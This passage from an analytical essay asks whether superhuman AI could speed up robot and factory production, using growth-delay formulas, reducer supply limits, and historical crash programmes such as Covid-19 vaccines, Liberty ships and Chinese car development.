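A literal 50-fold speedup would mean building each factory in one to two weeks. Tesla's Shanghai plant would have had to be built 12 to 24 times faster than it was. Ordinary concrete wouldn't reach full strength in that time, so most of the factory would have to arrive as finished pieces.

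The requirement is less strict than Forethought suggests, because owners can start the next factories before the current ones open. If a factory takes *T* to build and capacity doubles every *D*, then:

**Capacity under construction / capacity in operation = 2^(*T*/*D*) − 1**

If factories take a year to build and capacity doubles every five months, the capacity under construction must be more than four times the capacity in operation. That is possible in principle, but the existing factories and their suppliers would have to produce all that equipment long before it brought in any revenue. If factories take six months to build and capacity doubles every year, the ratio is only about 0.4.

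Fast growth also raises the factory cost per robot. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 100,000 robots a year. If the owner recovers the cost over ten years, the factory adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot. If the owner has to recover it in one year, the factory adds $10,000. Forethought uses this reasoning for its tenfold increase in factory cost per robot.

The factory would still work after the first year, so it may seem odd to write it off so soon. The reason is that money has better uses in a booming economy. If other machines would turn $1 billion into $2 billion within a year, a factory has to earn a similar return to be worth building. For a growth rate of *g* and a factory that lasts *L* years, the amount it must earn each year is:

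**Yearly charge = factory cost × *g* / (1 − e^(−*gL*))**

This gives a somewhat smaller penalty than Forethought's shortcut, because the factory keeps earning after the first doubling. The table assumes a ten-year life and compares the charge with spreading the cost evenly.

| Doubling time of the robots | Forethought's method | Yearly charge formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 times the factory cost per robot | 3.6 times |
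| 1 year | 10 times | 6.9 times |
| 5 months | 24 times | 17 times |

In the example, a one-year doubling time would add about $5,900 to the cost of each robot. That might hardly matter for a $100,000 robot, but it would be a large increase for a $20,000 one. The makers of gearboxes, motors and steel would also have higher costs at their own plants, so the total increase would be larger. Forethought thinks the penalties become small at a doubling time of about two years.

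### Designing around scarce parts

The best counterargument is that a superhuman designer could work around all these limits by choosing parts that are easy to get, simplifying the robot, making the scarce part in-house, or building a cheaper kind of factory. Reducers are a good test of this because Denain and Rivière consider them the part most likely to limit humanoid production.

A reducer is a precision gearbox that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong motion of a joint. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The robot in Denain and Rivière's estimate uses six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is only about six times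 China's production rate alone in the first half of 2026. The real limit is lower because other industries also need reducers.

Swapping one type of reducer for another doesn't help much. The robot also has about 12 strain wave gears, a compact type used in wrists and fingers, and the world makes about 12 million of those a year. If all three types were interchangeable, the 17 million reducers would supply about 770,000 robots a year, at 22 each.

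Even if robots used no reducers, a shortage of another part would limit production. The table shows how many humanoids current production of the remaining parts could support, assuming that none of the changes requires more of those parts.

| Parts the design avoids | Next part to run short | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | Strain wave gears | 1 million |
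| All precision reducers | Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Those sensors and encoders as well | Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Roller screws as well | Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million |
| All precision screws as well | Motion controllers | 3.75 million |

A humanoid without precision reducers would be a remarkable design, but it would raise the limit only 2.5 times. The later figures are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about how many of these parts they make. Even so, a designer would have to avoid several kinds of parts at once to raise the limit tenfold.

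Making more reducers looks more promising. They need tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of chips, and they don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Suppliers of sensors and screws would have to expand too.

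A robot maker could also produce reducers in-house, as Figure does with its actuators. It would no longer have to wait for reducer suppliers, but it may have to wait for the machines that cut and grind gears. Binder expects machine tools to be in short supply at the start of an industrial boom. AI could look for gear-making machines in other industries, such as car transmission manufacturing, but some may not be precise enough.

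Better control software might avoid the wait for precision reducers by letting robots use cheaper gearboxes. Denain and Rivière point out that software has often compensated for limited robot hardware, and that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. An AI that could sense and correct the slack in a cheap gearbox might not need a precise one, though engineers would still have to test how quickly the cheaper gears wear out.

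Simpler robot designs also prevent new parts shortages. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other companies copied this design, the number of reducers per robot could triple, which would lower the limit from 500,000 robots to under 170,000. Many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't need such hands, so an AI trying to build as many robots as possible would probably start with simpler ones.

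Factories could also be cheap and short-lived, like Binder's solar panels. This could make sense in an economy that doubles every year, which would grow about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. Binder estimates that redesigning buildings and equipment to be cheaper and less durable could raise the annual growth rate from 0.68 to as much as about 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings. But the estimates behind this figure are guesses by the AI model Claude, with no measurements to support them. Some parts can't become much cheaper, such as foundations and cables, because they still have to carry the same loads and currents.

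An engineer who commented on Binder's work made the more radical proposal of shrinking the machines. He argued that most industrial processes run about five times faster in a machine a fifth of the size, and estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Its products would weigh 1/125 as much, so it would eventually have to build full-sized machines. Nobody has built such a shop, and the estimate again leaves out the time engineers would need to develop it.

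Designing around scarce parts seems to work better for a single project than when the whole industry is expanding. One company can switch to a common motor or gearbox and save months of waiting. In the invented project, this might cut the eight months of tooling and supply to little more than the 12 weeks needed to make the tools. But if every company switched to the same part, it would soon be scarce too.

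### How growth can be fast when construction is slow

An economy can double faster than it builds a factory, as long as it always has enough factories under construction. Binder illustrates this with an economy that has a single industry. If it would grow at a rate of *r* without delays, and new equipment starts working after a delay of *T* years, then:

**Growth rate = *r* × e^(−growth rate × *T*)**

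The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a given delay reduces growth more when growth is faster. This table compares present-day equipment, using an *r* of 0.8 a year (close to Binder's result for present-day industry without delays), with equipment ten times as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time with today's equipment | Doubling time with equipment ten times as productive |
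|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

With today's equipment, the economy doubles in less than two years even with a two-year delay. With equipment ten times as productive and the same delay, it doubles every eight months, so builders started today's new factories when the economy was an eighth of its present size. The better equipment makes growth less than three times faster with the delay, compared with ten times faster without it.

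The average wait before materials become useful is also shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months but the last ones hardly wait at all, so Binder treats the average delay as about half the construction time. In his full model, he more cautiously uses six months for buildings. Even with the rising cost of mining and energy included, output in that model doubles in 1.2 years, or in nine months if every plant runs nonstop.

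Binder leaves queues out of these calculations. This makes sense for steady growth, where suppliers expand as fast as their customers, so orders don't pile up, but it is too optimistic for the start of a boom, when transformer makers would have to serve customers they hadn't planned for.

Another reason delays are most harmful at the start is that few of the necessary factories are under construction yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* calculates how long the output of utilities, mainly electricity, would take to double if an automated economy reinvested as much as it usefully could.

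| Average delay for new equipment and buildings | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 1.4 more years |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 more years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 2.2 more years |

A one-year delay adds more than three years to the first doubling but less than one year to the second. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and machines would save only a few months, because people still need most of what those assets produce. An individual robot maker can save more than a year by converting a car plant, but that doesn't supply the extra electricity the whole economy would need.

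AI may help most with these delays by ordering early. It could reserve transformers and start on the buildings before it finished designing the robot, as Chevron did with its turbines. The company might not need everything it ordered, but a standard building and a spare transformer would be easy to sell in a boom.

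## Have crash programmes ever made engineering ten times faster?

In a crash programme, a government or company spends almost whatever it takes to finish something quickly. Such programmes show how much faster whole projects go when money and priority are nearly unlimited but humans still do all the thinking. Unlike a test of simulation software, they include the factories, suppliers and approvals.

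By the usual measure, at least one crash programme made development more than ten times faster. Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, when a decade or more is normal. But much of that speed came from research done before the pandemic and from removing delays. The gains in wartime industry and car development have been smaller.

### Sudden rises in demand

Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after several sudden rises in demand. In this table, a yearly multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last two columns convert the multipliers into doubling times.

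| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
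| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |

They conclude that demand shocks raised the yearly multiplier by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. Rubber is well above that range and drones are slightly below it. A similar shock today might shorten the doubling time for four-legged robots from 10 months to between 5 and 8. Robot arms, wheeled robots and drones might double every 10 to 16 months.

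The ratio of multipliers understates how much faster output grew. The multiplier for American fighters rose by a factor of 2.2, but their doubling time fell by a factor of 4.6. For the other products that were already growing, doubling time fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. These numbers don't measure how long engineers took to design a new fighter or tank, because a country can make far more fighters without finishing the next model any sooner.

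Synthetic rubber output grew fastest, partly because it started from almost nothing, but it still took four years to become an industry despite huge government spending. At 4.65 times a year, output grows about a hundredfold in three years and 470-fold in four.

However, rubber factories don't build other rubber factories, so the government could in principle have ordered them all at once. The bigger problem was probably a shortage of existing factories to convert. Carmakers already had buildings, machines and trained workers when they switched to tanks. A new chemical industry needs factories for both the rubber and its ingredients, and people who know how to run them.

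### Covid-19 vaccines

*How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* (King, 2024) reports that companies developed a highly effective mRNA vaccine in 11 months. Vaccine development normally takes 10 to 15 years, according to GAO, the US government's audit office, so this was 11 to 16 times faster.

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took almost none of the 11 months between the release of the virus's genome and US authorisation. According to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence two days after China shared the genome. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later, and US authorisation took another 277 days. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the project by only two days, or 0.6%.

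The design was so quick because researchers had already done the hard part. Work on related coronaviruses had shown which protein to target, and companies had spent about two decades learning how to stabilise mRNA, deliver it into cells and limit the immune system's reaction to it. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* adds that universities do much of the research on vaccines, so there were many early-stage ideas that still needed funding.

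Government money allowed vaccine companies to overlap steps they would normally do in sequence. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review of the American vaccine programme, reports that the US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Companies combined phases of human trials and ran some animal studies alongside them. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, even though a failed trial would have made those doses worthless.

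Regulators also moved faster. McKinsey's analysis *Fast-forward* says they processed applications to begin testing in humans in less than a week instead of the usual 30 days. They reviewed later results as they came in, without waiting for a complete file.

The pandemic itself shortened the trials. A trial can show that a vaccine works only after enough participants have caught the disease, so:

**Waiting time = infections needed / (people in the comparison group × infection rate)**

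Suppose a trial needs 150 infections in a comparison group of 15,000 people. If 0.5% of them catch the disease each month, the trial takes two months. If only 0.05% do, it takes 20 months. Engineers testing a robot for rare failures face the same kind of long wait as in the second case.

Manufacturing was harder to speed up. GAO reports that one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. Pfizer had no time to develop larger equipment for one important step, so it ran many small mixers in parallel. A robot maker in a hurry could similarly copy a production line that already works, even if a larger one would eventually be cheaper.

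### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo ship that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. Sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, according to *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999). In 1943, each ship took about 85 days and the yards delivered an average of 3.4 a day, according to *Liberty Ships Part 3*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The yards must therefore have had almost 300 ships under construction at any time.

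Much of this output came from repeating one design and from reorganising the work. Builders made large sections away from the berth, then assembled the ship on the berth and launched it. If half of an 85-day job moves off the berth, the berth can take a new ship about every six weeks instead of every twelve. The yard's output doubles, even though each ship still takes 85 days to build.

Thompson found that practice alone did not explain why workers building Liberty ships became more productive, though economists have often used the ships as an example of such learning by doing. In an earlier version of the paper (1997), he linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment and lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew.

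The published version (2001) concludes that part of the measured gain in productivity came from lowering quality, and that including the new data on equipment changes the estimates of learning. This is also a reason for caution about experience curves, since costs can fall because of investment or worse products as well as practice.

Naval Gazing attributes the fractures mainly to design flaws that made cracks more likely, combined with poor welding. Small changes to the design largely solved the problem. Superhuman engineers might have caught the design flaws before the yards copied them hundreds of times, if they had known enough about how the welded steel would behave.

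### Chinese carmakers

Cars are a closer comparison for humanoid robots, because both need thousands of parts, moulded and stamped components, and long durability tests. Fierce competition has pushed Chinese carmakers to develop cars about twice as fast as most foreign rivals, though they don't have unlimited money. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that new electric models take them about 24 months, compared with 40 to 50 months elsewhere. McKinsey used company announcements, outside data and interviews to estimate how development time is divided.

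| Change | Months saved | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient testing | 9 to 11 | Simulation replaces up to half of the physical prototypes |
| Separating software from hardware | 3 to 10 | Engineers can finish some software after the car is on sale |
| In-house parts and closer work with suppliers | 3 to 4 | Less time choosing suppliers and negotiating |
| Better tooling | 1 to 4 | Toolmakers start earlier; test parts come from cheap temporary moulds |
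| Fewer and more standard parts | 1 to 3 | New models reuse tested components |
| Faster decisions | 1 to 3 | A few executives meet several times a week |

These savings add up to 18 to 35 months, but the gap to explain is 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap.

Employees at these companies also work longer hours. Mwanaspoti's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a reprint of a 2025 Reuters investigation, quotes a senior engineer at the carmaker Chery who says employees often work six 12-hour days a week, or 72 hours, which is 1.8 times a standard 40-hour week. At the premium brand Zeekr, engineers in China pass their work to colleagues in Sweden at the end of the day, which allows up to 20 hours of continuous development. An AI could work all 168 hours of the week and wouldn't lose time in handovers.

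A Zeekr manager estimates that development would take two or three times as long with older processes, in which departments wait for one another instead of working in parallel. Suppliers interviewed for AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed* also credit coordination rather than haste. Foreign companies can copy much of this. Renault developed its new electric Twingo in China in 21 months, and TechSpot reports that Renault's next small car, the Dacia Hipster, should take 16.

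AI may shorten car development further, but the forecasts are modest. The design firm IAT and China's carmakers' association estimate that AI could make 18 months the new standard, according to NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*. That would be only 1.3 times faster than the current two years or so. However, the estimate is for present-day AI, used by carmakers that still have human engineers and managers.

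Regulators may now stop the fastest carmakers from shortening development much further. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that some have tried to develop a car in 12 months. On 10 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed that new models undergo at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests and at least a year of environmental tests, covering two winters and a summer.

A car averaging 60 kilometres an hour for 20 hours a day would cover the distance in 25 days, so distance isn't the main obstacle. But if the year of environmental tests can't be shortened, a carmaker could be at most about four times as fast as a rival that takes 50 months, and twice as fast as one that takes 24, even if every other step were instant. The draft allows off-season tests and climate chambers where they are at least as effective as road tests, so better test equipment and models might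 matter more than faster design.

### What money can buy and what AI would add

The methods behind these gains differ in how much they depend on intelligence.

| Source of the time saved | Example | Are money and permission enough? | What superhuman AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps | Combined vaccine trials; parallel car teams | Mostly | Better plans and fewer steps to redo |
| Building before approval | Vaccine doses made during trials | Yes | Better bets on which product will pass |
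| Faster official reviews | Vaccine applications processed in a week | Mostly | Instant paperwork and faster checks |
| Relaxed requirements | Fewer road tests for cars | Yes | Simulations that can safely replace more tests |
| Prior research | Two decades of work on mRNA | No, because the work must come first | Much faster theory and better experiments |
| Repetition and reuse | Liberty ships; standard car parts | Mostly | Faster learning and better reuse of old designs |
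| Better design | Changes that reduced cracking in ships | No | Earlier discovery of faults |

A robot company with enough money could already make many of these time savings without AI. But most companies can't afford to risk billions on products that may fail, so better predictions from AI might let ordinary projects run more like crash programmes.

AI might help most with prior research, because no amount of spending could produce two decades of it once the pandemic had begun. For robots, the equivalent would be developing good motors, hands and control software before demand rises sharply.

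### Are the comparisons fair?

Famous crash programmes are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that worked. King counts 369 Covid-19 vaccine candidates within two years, of which 32 received some form of authorisation by the end of 2021. Only five had a major effect on deaths worldwide that year. Novavax had a candidate by April 2020 and received US government funding, but European regulators and the World Health Organization didn't authorise its vaccine until December 2021. King reports that most of the delay came from problems with manufacturing and quality.

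*Challenges and Issues of Anti-SARS-CoV-2 Vaccines* reports that in an earlier emergency, vaccination against Ebola could begin only after five years, even though developers had overlapped the trial phases. Compared with the Ebola vaccine, the 11-month Covid-19 vaccines were about five times faster, rather than 11 to 16 times. Still, trying many candidates can save time if society needs only one to succeed quickly. A government that wanted robots urgently could fund dozens of designs and mass-produce the first good one.

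The normal durations also include a lot of waiting. *How did scientists manage to develop safe COVID-19 vaccines*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, says that human trials can take up to a decade because of grant applications, approvals, negotiations with manufacturers and recruitment. Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* says that developers cut the waiting but kept the safety tests.

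Suppose a project takes ten years, eight of which are spent waiting. Removing all the waiting makes the project five times faster, even though no engineer or laboratory works faster. If AI then doubles the speed of the remaining work, the total speedup is ten, but AI accounts for only a factor of two. It would account for more if it also removed the waiting, for example by writing the grant applications.

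Quality is the most serious objection, because some apparent speedups only postpone the work. According to China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026), one maker of electric and hybrid cars did only 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests physically and simulated the rest. A Tongji University professor blames rust in quickly developed cars on skipped humidity and corrosion tests. If customers find the faults instead, testing has effectively continued after the launch. A Gasgoo researcher says that companies that have already cut everything else have only verification left to cut.

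Longer tests wouldn't catch every fault, though. NDTV mentions reports of batteries failing in some cars after 150,000 kilometres, five times the proposed test distance. Fast development doesn't always mean poor quality, either. The Reuters investigation notes that Chinese models have consistently earned top ratings in European crash tests, although those tests don't measure whether the suspension lasts. Toyota engineers who worked with the Chinese carmaker BYD were impressed by its speed but worried about long-term reliability.

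Contamination at a single vaccine factory in Maryland forced the disposal of 75 million doses and stopped production for months. Haste may not have caused this, but a programme that relies on a few rushed factories has less room for such mistakes.

### Does history set a ceiling?

No past programme had millions of expert engineers who could work around the clock. Wartime governments could move people between industries, but they couldn't produce a million experienced toolmakers in a week. Large human teams also lose time training newcomers and keeping one another informed, whereas copies of the same AI could start with identical knowledge. Kokotajlo and Lifland were imagining this kind of workforce when they guessed that superintelligences could convert industry five times faster than wartime governments did.

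Superhuman AI might exceed the historical speedups, because human thinking still slowed parts of these programmes, including Novavax's manufacturing and the diagnosis of cracks in the ships. With superhuman engineers, the vaccine companies might also have developed mRNA technology years earlier, or found a process that was easier to run in many factories.

We can learn more about the limits from the time that remained despite all the money and urgency. Another tenfold speedup for Moderna's vaccine would have meant going from genome to authorisation in about five weeks. But the trials gave participants two doses and then monitored them for about two months. Even a million extra engineers couldn't have finished in five weeks without convincing regulators to accept a shorter trial or a different kind of evidence.
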